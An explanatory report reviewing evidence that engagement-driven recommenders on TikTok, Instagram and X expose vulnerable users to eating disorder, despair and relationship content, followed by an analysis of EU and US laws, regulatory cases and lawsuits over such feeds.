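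"Potentially harmful" is a broad label here. The largest groups were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", or insisting on cheerfulness whatever the problem. The classifier was also unreliable, scoring about 65% against a human annotator on a measure where 100% means finding every harmful video with no false alarms.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on a user's feed, because mental health videos never completely disappeared, even for accounts that skipped them. The audit can't establish this because it had no comparison accounts that made no search. New TikTok users may see a few such videos without searching, especially since the audit counted any video about psychological well-being.

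A recommender that uses only behaviour data could produce the same pattern by showing each account what similar viewers went on to watch. If TikTok's model could reliably tell a therapist's advice from a video that makes despair look attractive, the company could demote the second kind before anyone in distress saw it. If the objective were engagement, the model could instead use the same ability to find the kind of sad video that keeps a particular viewer watching. The audit tested neither use, though the suicide videos in the help-seekers' feeds suggest that any demotion was incomplete.

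### How fast, and for how long

*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which feeds filled with material matching an account's interests within about 200 recommendations. It reports that the median user sees about 90 videos a day, so reaching 200 would take a little over two days. Heavy users would reach 200 sooner. The 100 people who donated their histories for *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) saw an average of 332 videos a day.

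Earlier audits reported much faster exposure. *Exploring How Youth Use TikTok for Mental Health Information in British Columbia* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up accounts as teenagers and found eating disorder content every 4.1 minutes and self-harm or suicide content every 20 minutes. Audits disagree about whether accounts registered to younger users are shown more harmful content. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites a comparison of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds met harmful content sooner and more often than older accounts. A second audit, which Jamie and colleagues cite, found nearly identical rates for youth and adult accounts on TikTok, so registering as a child gave little protection in either audit.

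These figures go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform reproduce poorly and that their findings hold only briefly. TikTok's American service has also changed ownership since the January audit.

The donated histories suggest that real feeds stick to the same kinds of video less than the test accounts imply. Masood and colleagues used a multimodal model to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 groups, such as pets or cookery, by what they showed and how they sounded. On a typical day, a user spent half their viewing time on five groups, but about four of those five changed by the next day. Over six months, a person's top five groups accounted for only about 22% of their viewing time, so a feed that is narrow on one day can still be quite varied over several months.

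That average covers 100 mostly young people, though, and could hide a few who stayed on one subject for months. Although software that always lingers on distressing content behaves unlike most users, it may behave much like someone who is very unwell.

### Dieting videos and eating disorders

Meta has studied real teenagers with more information than outsiders can get. *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes internal research in which Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled what they had seen over three months.

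| Share of what they saw | 223 who often felt bad | The others |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Posts on mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

Meta's researchers said they could not establish the causal direction. The posts may have made some teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts. Both could also happen if a teenager who already felt bad lingered on one such post and a recommender that learns from watch time then showed them many more, making them feel worse.

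The study also found that Meta's existing tools, which were designed to catch violations of Instagram's rules, missed 98.5% of the content that broke no rule but that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had only recently begun to build a detector for this content. A general model that processes every post could plausibly find far more of it, which is probably the strongest practical argument for recommenders that read content. But a score for how strongly a post focuses on bodies can be used either to filter the post out of a teenager's feed or to help predict that the teenager will stop and look at it. Meta, which faces lawsuits over harm to minors, says it has since halved the age-restricted content that teenagers see.

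*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared 1.03 million videos delivered to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained disproportionately many videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, as well as some that promoted the disorders. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), found that these users were much more likely to receive dieting videos but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them, for example by liking them. The reviewers suspect that TikTok was responding to watch time. This fits the January audit, in which accounts changed their feeds without liking anything, and the donated histories, in which a like did not make the next 100 videos more similar to the liked one.

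The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent on TikTok, but those with eating disorders found it harder to stop. Measuring only total screen time would have missed this difference.

Trying to watch only helpful videos may not keep harmful ones out of a feed either. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, examined 250 posts with hashtags about recovering from an eating disorder. Half contained elements that could encourage an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons or images that idealise thinness. The researchers then classified the videos in 42 patients' feeds by hashtag. Patients who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders, with a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much TikTok each person watched.

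Patients may linger on both kinds of video, and a recommender that uses only behaviour would then have little basis for separating them. Hashtags don't separate them well either, because about a quarter of the videos the researchers identified carried both kinds of hashtag. A multimodal model could check whether a "recovery" video opens with a shot of an emaciated body. The 2026 review describes one multimodal detector, BigTokDetect, which combines pictures, on-screen text, sound and behavioural data to find videos that promote an unhealthy pursuit of muscularity. Such videos often get past keyword filters.

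Some videos would be hard to classify even with better detection. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), a study of unsafe videos recommended to children and teenagers, points out that videos meant to raise awareness of mental illness can cause anxiety by showing symptoms that viewers recognise in themselves. The same video may relieve one viewer and upset another, so a single harm score for each video will sometimes be wrong for a particular viewer.

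Short experiments show that some social media videos can make people feel worse. *#ForYou?* studied the effect of pro-anorexia TikTok videos on 273 women, and the 2026 review reports that such videos lower young women's satisfaction with their bodies immediately after viewing. The evidence on whether videos make people ill over longer periods is poor. A study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months found no effect of TikTok use on body image, but it was too small to detect a modest one. In a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates, those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive dieting videos. This suggests that illness can lead people to engage with such videos, whether or not the videos also worsen the illness.

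### Heavy use and mental health

There are far more studies of short video in general, but most of them measure how much people watched, not what they watched. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 58 studies with 96,676 participants. Heavier or more problematic use was correlated with more depression (0.24), anxiety (0.26) and loneliness (0.33). A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in use account for about 6% of the differences in depression.

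The link with poorer mental health comes mostly from *problematic* use, which researchers measure with questionnaires about dependence and loss of control. Measures of routine use, such as hours per day, had weaker and less consistent links, and the correlation with anxiety was almost zero (−0.02). That is reassuring for people who simply watch a lot. However, distress and impaired daily life are part of the definition of problematic use, so people who score high on it would tend to report poorer mental health even if the videos had no effect.

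*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), a meta-analysis of 71 studies, found a similarly weak link with mental health (−0.21) and a stronger one with attention (−0.38). It found no link with body image or self-esteem. This doesn't necessarily contradict the eating disorder research, because most people in the 71 studies probably didn't have feeds full of dieting videos, and an average over everyone can hide an effect on a small group.

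Both analyses mainly cover correlations at a single point in time. Of Tang's 58 studies, 52 surveyed people only once, and the researchers used only the first round of answers even from the longitudinal ones. All but three of the 58 studies came from China.

Longitudinal research suggests that some of the influence runs the other way. *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use*, a meta-analysis, found that lonely people are more likely to have problems with media use later. The correlation is 0.28 before adjustment and about 0.10 after adjusting for other factors. The results for social media alone are similar (0.26 and 0.12). In *Stable Co-Occurrence and Time-Specific Within-Person Associations Among Depressive Symptoms*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,062 Chinese adolescents three times and separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. They describe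 problematic internet use and depression as stably occurring together, with links within individuals only at particular times. Their study covers internet use in general.

Studies that record only hours of use reveal little about a recommender that changes which videos people watch, so donated viewing histories are a better source. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 surveyed TikTok users to donate their histories, which list each video and when it started. The time before the next video starts shows roughly how long the user watched each one. If researchers also used a model to analyse the videos, as Masood and colleagues did, they could examine what people had watched before their mood changed.

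### What a viewing history reveals

A feed can target someone's illness without identifying it, just by finding what people with similar histories watch. Whether somebody could identify the illness from the person's history is a separate question, and it matters for privacy.

The best-known evidence that sexuality can be inferred from online behaviour comes from a study of Facebook likes. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, its model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. Few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay, so the model relied on less obvious patterns. It used only records of which pages people had liked and did not analyse the content of those pages.

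Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested whether language models can infer facts about people from the ads a platform shows them. They used 435,314 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. In 2022, Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by politics, health causes or sexual orientation, but its system still learns who responds to which ads, so different groups see different ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad, then used the descriptions to guess facts about the person who had seen them.

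| | Gemini's guesses that were right | Random guesses based on national statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% |
| Age group | 41% | 15% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues call this accurate, but the model got party preference wrong more often than right. It was also compared with a weak baseline. Always guessing the nationally most popular party would have been right only 3% of the time, because the volunteers were so unlike the country as a whole. A guess based on the volunteers' own politics would have done much better. The model did better on age, missing by less than one bracket on average. The researchers did not test mood, sexuality or illness.

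The evidence on illness is indirect. The feeds of people with eating disorders differ on average from other people's, so they contain some information about the diagnosis, but the researchers in these studies did not try to diagnose individuals from their feeds. On mood, Jamie and colleagues cite research that found warning signs of a suicidal crisis weeks before an attempt, but the signs were in people's posts, which usually reveal more than what they watched.

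*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) examines what models can infer from everyday personal videos, and notes that researchers had already inferred health and sexual orientation from images and video. A platform that analyses every upload could make such inferences about people who appear in videos but never watch its feed.

Recommenders that understand content could make sensitive events in users' lives easier to detect and label, though both effects are inferences. A model that recognises what a video is about might need only a few evenings of viewing to detect a miscarriage or a bereavement, while a system that uses only behaviour would first need many users with similar histories. The model could also describe the event in words. A grieving user's embedding may already contain the information, but no employee or advertiser can read it there, while anyone with access could read the label "recently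 bereaved". The platform could also use that label to stop showing the person adverts for Father's Day.

However, the content of videos only partly predicts what a person will watch. Masood and colleagues used their analysis of videos to predict whether a person would watch more than a tenth of the next one, and were right about 70% of the time.

### Time taken from other people

Effects on relationships are harder to study because the other person may not use the app. Loss of time has the best causal evidence of the four ways a feed could affect relationships.

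For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. People spent part of that hour with friends and family and part watching television alone, so Facebook had displaced some time with friends and family, but far less than an hour a day.

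Studies of couples have measured the effects of phone use in general, regardless of what is on the screen. *Daily technology interruptions and emotional and relational well-being* (McDaniel and Drouin, 2019) analysed two weeks of diaries from 173 couples. On days when devices interrupted them more than usual, people felt worse about the relationship and reported more conflict over technology. The diaries don't establish which came first, since someone who has just argued with their partner may turn to a phone.

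*Smartphone use undermines enjoyment of face-to-face social interactions* (Dwyer, Kushlev and Dunn, 2018) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. About 300 people were asked to eat out with friends or family, with their phones either on the table or put away. Those with phones on the table felt more distracted and enjoyed the company less.

Neither study shows that a better recommender does more damage than email. If understanding content lets a recommender make a feed more absorbing, users should have less time for their partners, but the published increases in time spent are small. Kuaishou's new system raised time in the app by 0.54%, which is 19 seconds for someone who uses it for an hour a day. Such increases accumulate, and may be much larger for a few people, but nobody has linked them to effects on relationships.

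### Friends' posts and strangers' videos

The displacement of friends' posts is the best-measured change. Judge James Boasberg's November 2025 ruling in *FTC v. Meta*, an antitrust case that the US Federal Trade Commission lost, put the share of time that people spend on friends' content at 17% on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. According to figures Meta showed at the trial, the shares were 22% and 11% two years earlier. Meta had an interest in low numbers because it was arguing that it competes with TikTok and YouTube, not just with other networks for keeping up with friends.

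If total use grows, people can spend a smaller share of their time on friends' posts without spending fewer minutes on them. To keep those minutes constant over those two years, total time would have had to rise by 29% on Facebook and 57% on Instagram.

Friends' posts make up a measurably smaller share of the feed, but the claim that this has weakened friendships is an uncertain inference. Friends may have moved their news to private messages, and the posts people used to see included many holiday pictures that provoked envy. The role of content reading in the decline of friends' posts is also inferred. It helps a platform match a stranger's video to a viewer within minutes of its appearance, which makes strangers stronger competition for friends. But TikTok built its feed around strangers using mainly behavioural signals, and Meta followed it before any language model processed every post.

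The objective could have the opposite effect. X's formula, for example, gives heavy weight to replies between people who follow each other, which a platform could do without analysing the content of posts.

Sharing is the main counter-evidence. Sending a sister a stranger's video with the message "this is you" is a form of contact, and may start a conversation that a family photograph would not have. Masood and colleagues analysed roughly 40,000 shares from 54 TikTok users, or several hundred each over a period of months. Meta's largest recent ranking improvement on Reels also had one of its biggest effects on reshares. People clearly share a great deal, but these counts don't measure whether the recipients watched, replied or felt closer, or whether the video replaced a phone call.

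### Videos about partners

Suppose someone quarrels with their husband and that evening watches all of a video about signs of a failing marriage. The recommender then shows them more videos on the subject, some with sensible advice and some urging viewers to leave at the first disappointment. It also shows them couples who seem never to argue. After two weeks, their marriage looks worse to them, although nothing in it has changed.

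This is the most worrying of the four routes and has the least evidence. No audit appears to have tested whether feeds respond to signs of relationship trouble, and no study has followed couples to see what happened next. The concern is inferred from related research. TikTok showed much more content about distress to accounts that lingered on it, and could well do the same with break-ups. In research on body image, Griffiths and colleagues report that comparing oneself with people in videos explains part of the harm from fitness content. People with eating disorders also make such comparisons far more often than others. Comparing one's partner with the partners in videos might cause harm in the same way, but that is a guess.

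A recommender that reads content would produce this scenario more easily. A behaviour-only recommender can group people who watch the same break-up videos, while a model that analyses speech could find a new video about a user's exact complaint, such as a husband who never does the washing up. It could also detect when a run of videos gives only one side of the story, and insert one from a couples' counsellor.

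Deciding what counts as harm would still be difficult. Advice to leave is bad for a marriage that would have recovered, but it may be vital for someone whose partner is violent. The platform has the viewing history of one partner, perhaps both, but doesn't know which kind of marriage it is. If researchers found that such videos increased separations, they would also need to know whether the people who left were better off.

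### Fewer things in common

Masood and colleagues offer some evidence that feeds are moving away from the shared viewing that once let people assume their friends had seen the same programme the night before. Over about 160 days, the videos in people's histories had fewer and fewer likes, which the researchers take to mean that TikTok gradually replaces general hits with niche videos for each person. Part of the decline could be because videos from early in the period had had longer to collect likes when the researchers counted them. Popularity is also only an indirect measure of overlap, since two friends with the same niche interest might see many of the same obscure videos.

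YouTube's new retrieval model spread its recommendations over far more Shorts than the old one did, so any two people should also be less likely to have watched the same video. The model's ability to read content may not be the reason, though. Videos generated for a specific audience, like Kuaishou's advertisements, would reduce shared viewing even more, since people outside that audience may never see them.

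None of this research measures conversation, so the claim that unique feeds weaken relationships remains an inference. People with different feeds may have less to talk about, or they may show each other things they would never have found on their own, and sharing a video gives them a common reference.

### Support for people on their own

For isolated people, a feed of strangers can be better company than the people around them. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 British people aged 18 to 25 about eating disorder content on TikTok. They describe how communities on the app can help young people with eating disorders feel less alone, and how its algorithm can lead them into spirals of similar videos.

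Meta's *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) argues for such benefits in response to press reports about an internal slide. On 11 of the slide's 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse. The exception was body image, where one in three of the girls who struggled with it said Instagram made it worse. These are the girls' own judgements of cause, which could be wrong in either direction. Even if more girls said "better" than "worse", Instagram could still seriously harm those who said "worse".

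A recommender that reads content could plausibly help someone with a rare illness by finding the one person who has posted about it, before enough other patients have watched the video to reveal a pattern. It would still have to choose suitable videos to show next. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes 31 British adults with past or current eating disorders who had looked for recovery and well-being content. They described being drawn into repeated videos about weight loss and beauty.

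## Laws, lawsuits and enforcement

Laws against illegal content don't cover many of the dieting and despair videos that reach vulnerable people, because those videos are legal. Many also break no platform rule. Governments have begun to regulate the recommender itself, mostly with rules written for feeds that learn from users' behaviour. Those rules are awkward to apply when a model also analyses each post.

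### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Instagram, TikTok and X. The European Commission enforces those duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language. In the text published by the Council of the EU, these include the most significant criteria for suggesting something to a user, and platforms must give reasons for their relative importance. A model's analysis of a video is harder to explain than a criterion like "videos you watched to the end", because it may reach the ranker as an embedding, a list of numbers that mean nothing individually. A company could write "what the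 video is about", which would be accurate but wouldn't tell users whether the model had detected plumbing or raised voices. Article 27 doesn't explicitly require platforms to disclose weights, prompts or error rates.

It is also unclear when a label counts as a main parameter. X's label for reply bait can cut a post's score by more than 90%, but it doesn't affect most posts.

Under Article 17, platforms must give creators an explanation when they demote a post for being illegal or against their terms, and must say whether they used automated means. A spam label that keeps a post out of strangers' feeds would probably require an explanation, but a low quality score might not. If the terms don't prohibit low-quality posts, the company can call the score ordinary ranking and give no explanation, even though the creator may lose the same audience.

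Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling", according to Article 38, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. A feed can satisfy this rule and still rank posts by their content. Suppose a platform orders its unprofiled feed by the value scores from the earlier example, +0.5 for the repair guide and −0.5 for the quarrel. Everyone would see the guide first, because the system evaluates only the videos. The ranking would not depend on predictions about users, but any political bias in the model would affect all of them.

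It is harder to tell whether a feed uses profiling when it picks each video for its resemblance to the one on screen. Such a feed needs no stored history, but it responds to something the viewer did a few seconds ago. A video can also contain personal data about the people in it, and Article 38 doesn't specify whose profiling it means.

The duty to assess risk suits content-reading recommenders best. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks" from the design or functioning of their systems, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, elections and mental well-being. They must do this every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take effective measures to reduce the risks. These duties cover both what a system detects in a post and the system's objective, so they don't depend on what counts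 as a parameter or a profile. But a company could argue that sending every post through a language model merely improves an input, and so needs no assessment before launch.

According to the law firm Freshfields, Article 40 gives regulators and vetted researchers access to data. For a recommender that analyses content, the useful data would include the labels the model gave each video. From viewing records alone, researchers can see that someone received forty dieting videos in an evening, but not whether the platform had identified them as dieting content and recommended them anyway.

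In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for inadequate researcher access to data, deceptive design and poor advertising transparency, The Decoder reported. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

### The Commission's cases

Four actions in 2026 bear directly on recommenders.

| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
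|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | X | Grok's functions on X, and the Grok-based recommender | Investigation |
| February | TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including their recommenders | Preliminary finding |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which the company can answer before the Commission decides.

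The X case began after users asked Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. The European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had assessed that risk before adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended proceedings it had opened in December 2023 so that they cover X's "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system", according to the press release carried by IT-Online.

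Investigators will have to establish which part of X's recommender changed. In the published code, the ranker doesn't receive a post's words or pictures, but a separate service uses Grok to label posts. If the main change was to the ranker, the relevant risks are those of a better engagement predictor. If Grok's labels determine which posts are shown to people who don't follow the author, errors and political bias in the labels matter more.

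In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that regulators who can't enforce the law on images of child sexual abuse will be able to enforce it on more contested content. Videos about sadness, which are legal, are much more contested than those images.

### TikTok and the fifth sad video

The November case against TikTok directly addresses such videos. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said the case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

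Investigators chose about 20,000 videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and analysed them with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They also used TikTok's internal documents and data, but one official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The investigators concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

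The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. The concern is how TikTok uses behavioural data, but the remedy would also need some understanding of content. To stop showing a user one video after another about loneliness, the system has to recognise which videos are about loneliness, including those posted a minute ago.

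TikTok already tries to do this with what it calls dispersion, which avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found no figure in the company's 2025 risk report for how much repetition TikTok tolerates. The risk report puts rabbit holes in a broad category with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rates the whole category "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them.

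As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, and Isola points out that removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. Isola proposes measuring how often, and for how long, users receive sequences that are harmful because of repetition.

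TikTok may have had better evidence than it gave the Commission. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok had kept a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repeated exposure, and perhaps whether they affected well-being.

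The Commission's evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and only TikTok can examine the file. The Journal reported that TikTok had already rejected the February findings on addictive design as "categorically false".

### What "less engagement-oriented" would mean

The European Commission's demands of Meta are similar but vaguer. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that Meta disregarded information about how long minors use its apps at night, and offered time-management tools that users can easily dismiss. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram continues.

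Nineteen days later, Meta told investors about the ranking change that had raised Instagram sessions. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) contrasted that announcement with the lawsuits accusing Meta of making its apps addictive.

Nobody has defined "less engagement-oriented". Meta could reduce the weight on predicted watch time or give more weight to survey answers, but its survey model for Facebook Reels raised engagement as well as ratings. A regulator might therefore approve of giving survey answers more weight if it looked at the formula, but might not if it looked at time spent. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and sees the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

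EU guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, are more specific. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, says they are the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling, from explicit input, such as survey answers. They also recommend that users' feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed. A request that expires after three days, as on Threads, would hardly meet that standard, though Meta launched that feature outside the EU.

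The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A model's description of a video is not an engagement signal, which could create a loophole. A platform could add a topic label as an input, continue to maximise watch time, and argue that it no longer relies solely on engagement. Closing the loophole would require a rule about what the recommender optimises for as well as its inputs.

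Article 9 of the EU's proposed KIDS Act would forbid social media designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). A feed tuned for long sessions might break that rule regardless of what inputs it used. The protections would apply by default until a platform established that a user was over 18. But the bill needs the support of the European Parliament and member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

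### Sensitive inferences and manipulation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data that reveal someone's health, sexual orientation, political opinions or certain other characteristics. Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to use such data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the restriction also covers information from which someone could infer such a fact. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the restriction applies even if the information is incorrect.

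If a platform labels a video "about recovering from an eating disorder" and adds that label to the viewing history of someone who watches such videos every night, the label may reveal something about that person's health. An embedding could contain the same information without the words, which would make it much harder for an outsider to prove that the company had inferred an illness.

The protection also has odd limits. An inference about a miscarriage falls under the stricter rules because it is health information, but the label "recently bereaved" gets only the ordinary protection for personal data because bereavement isn't on the GDPR's list.

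Article 26 of the DSA bans ads based on profiling that uses these sensitive categories, but the ban doesn't cover ordinary recommended videos. Even for ads, a system that learns who clicks on what may reach the same people without anyone labelling them by category, and the company could argue that it never used sensitive data.

These limits can make it harder to protect people, since a platform may have to infer that someone has an eating disorder before it can keep dieting videos away from them. It could avoid this inference by limiting how often every user sees such videos, but that would also affect people who just want to learn to cook low-fat meals.

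Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also covers systems that have this distorting effect without the company intending it.

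Few feeds would clearly meet all those conditions. If someone watches seven videos after wanting five, a regulator would struggle to call the lost time significant harm, or to prove which video impaired their decision. The case would be stronger against a system that learned to show despairing videos to people who are already unwell. The AI Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. That ban could cover people with some psychiatric illnesses, but probably not someone who is tired and upset after a quarrel.

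The European Parliament wanted to classify large platforms' recommenders as high-risk AI, which would have brought much heavier duties. The final AI Act left them off the high-risk list, so the DSA remains the main European law on feeds.

### The Los Angeles verdict and the Meta settlement

American cases have relied mostly on older law about negligence and consumer protection. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Lawyers had chosen the case as a test for thousands of similar claims, though the verdict doesn't bind other courts.

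The jurors were instructed not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the videos the woman saw. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers targeted features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The distinction between features and content is workable when a recommender uses only data on what keeps people watching, but it is much less clear when the recommender picks a video because a model has detected an emaciated body in it.

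The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland in August and ended within about a week. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years. The deal covers 48 states and needed court approval. New Mexico and Florida stayed out. New Mexico had already won its own trial against Meta, and Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak. Individuals and school districts can still sue.

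Press reports gave different totals because there are two agreements. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) describes a separate agreement with Texas, which presumably accounts for most of the difference.

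Meta owes the full $18 billion only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, so it may end up paying much less, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026).

The best-publicised terms are default time limits for young users and an end to visible "like" counts. Meta also agreed to keep children under 13 off its apps and put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. These measures may reduce how long teenagers scroll, but none of them changes what the recommender maximises. Commission officials made a similar complaint about TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama, telling journalists that it "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

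### State laws on feeds for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, prohibit platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed mainly as one that recommends posts using information associated with the user or their device. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow and search for what they want.

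The definition covers X's ranker and most of TikTok's feed, but it would not cover a feed that ranks posts by their content without using data about the viewer. A platform could have a model score every video for how hard it is to stop watching, then show the highest-scoring ones to every teenager in the state. That feed does not appear to count as addictive under either law. A feed that stores a teenager's request for calmer videos might need parental consent, because the request is information from the user. Both laws have exceptions for requests, but these mainly cover requests for particular posts or creators.

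New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules, and her office published a draft in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law in court, arguing that it violates freedom of speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a provision on like counts. The judges held that NetChoice couldn't make that argument for all its members together, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits that November. Until 2027, the California law applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From 2027, platforms must take steps to establish users' ages.

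Other governments' approaches range from limits on single features to outright bans for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personalization and Youth Online* (2026) finds no consensus among them and concludes that every option has drawbacks.

### Is a feed speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper does. In a footnote, the Court said it did not address feeds that respond solely to how users act online, without regard to independent content standards.

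Few large feeds rely only on users' behaviour, because most demote at least some posts for their content. But the ranking stage of many feeds comes close. X's ranker, for example, predicts what users will do from what they have done, and X assesses content at other stages.

Using a model to judge content could strengthen a platform's claim to legal protection. Suppose a company instructs its model to prefer calm, practical videos, and so ranks a repair guide above a quarrel that would hold more viewers. The company is acting on a view about what is worth watching, even though it loses some engagement. X applied a standard of this kind when it decided not to count replies to bait.

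However, a platform can analyse content without having a standard for judging it. At Xiaohongshu, a multimodal model analyses each new post so that the ranker can predict clicks more accurately. An American platform with that design would have a weak claim, because the company takes no position on whether a post is good. Its engineers' papers could even be used as evidence against it, since such papers tend to describe the objective as predicted engagement.

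Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised another difficulty in a separate opinion. If a company uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful, it isn't obvious that a person has made the expressive choice. The re-ranking study of YouTube's sidebar gives this doubt some support, because different models applied the same instruction about "legitimate" viewpoints very differently. A company could reply that it chose the model and tested the results, and is therefore responsible for them, just as editors are responsible for pages their staff put together. That reply is stronger if the company did test the results.

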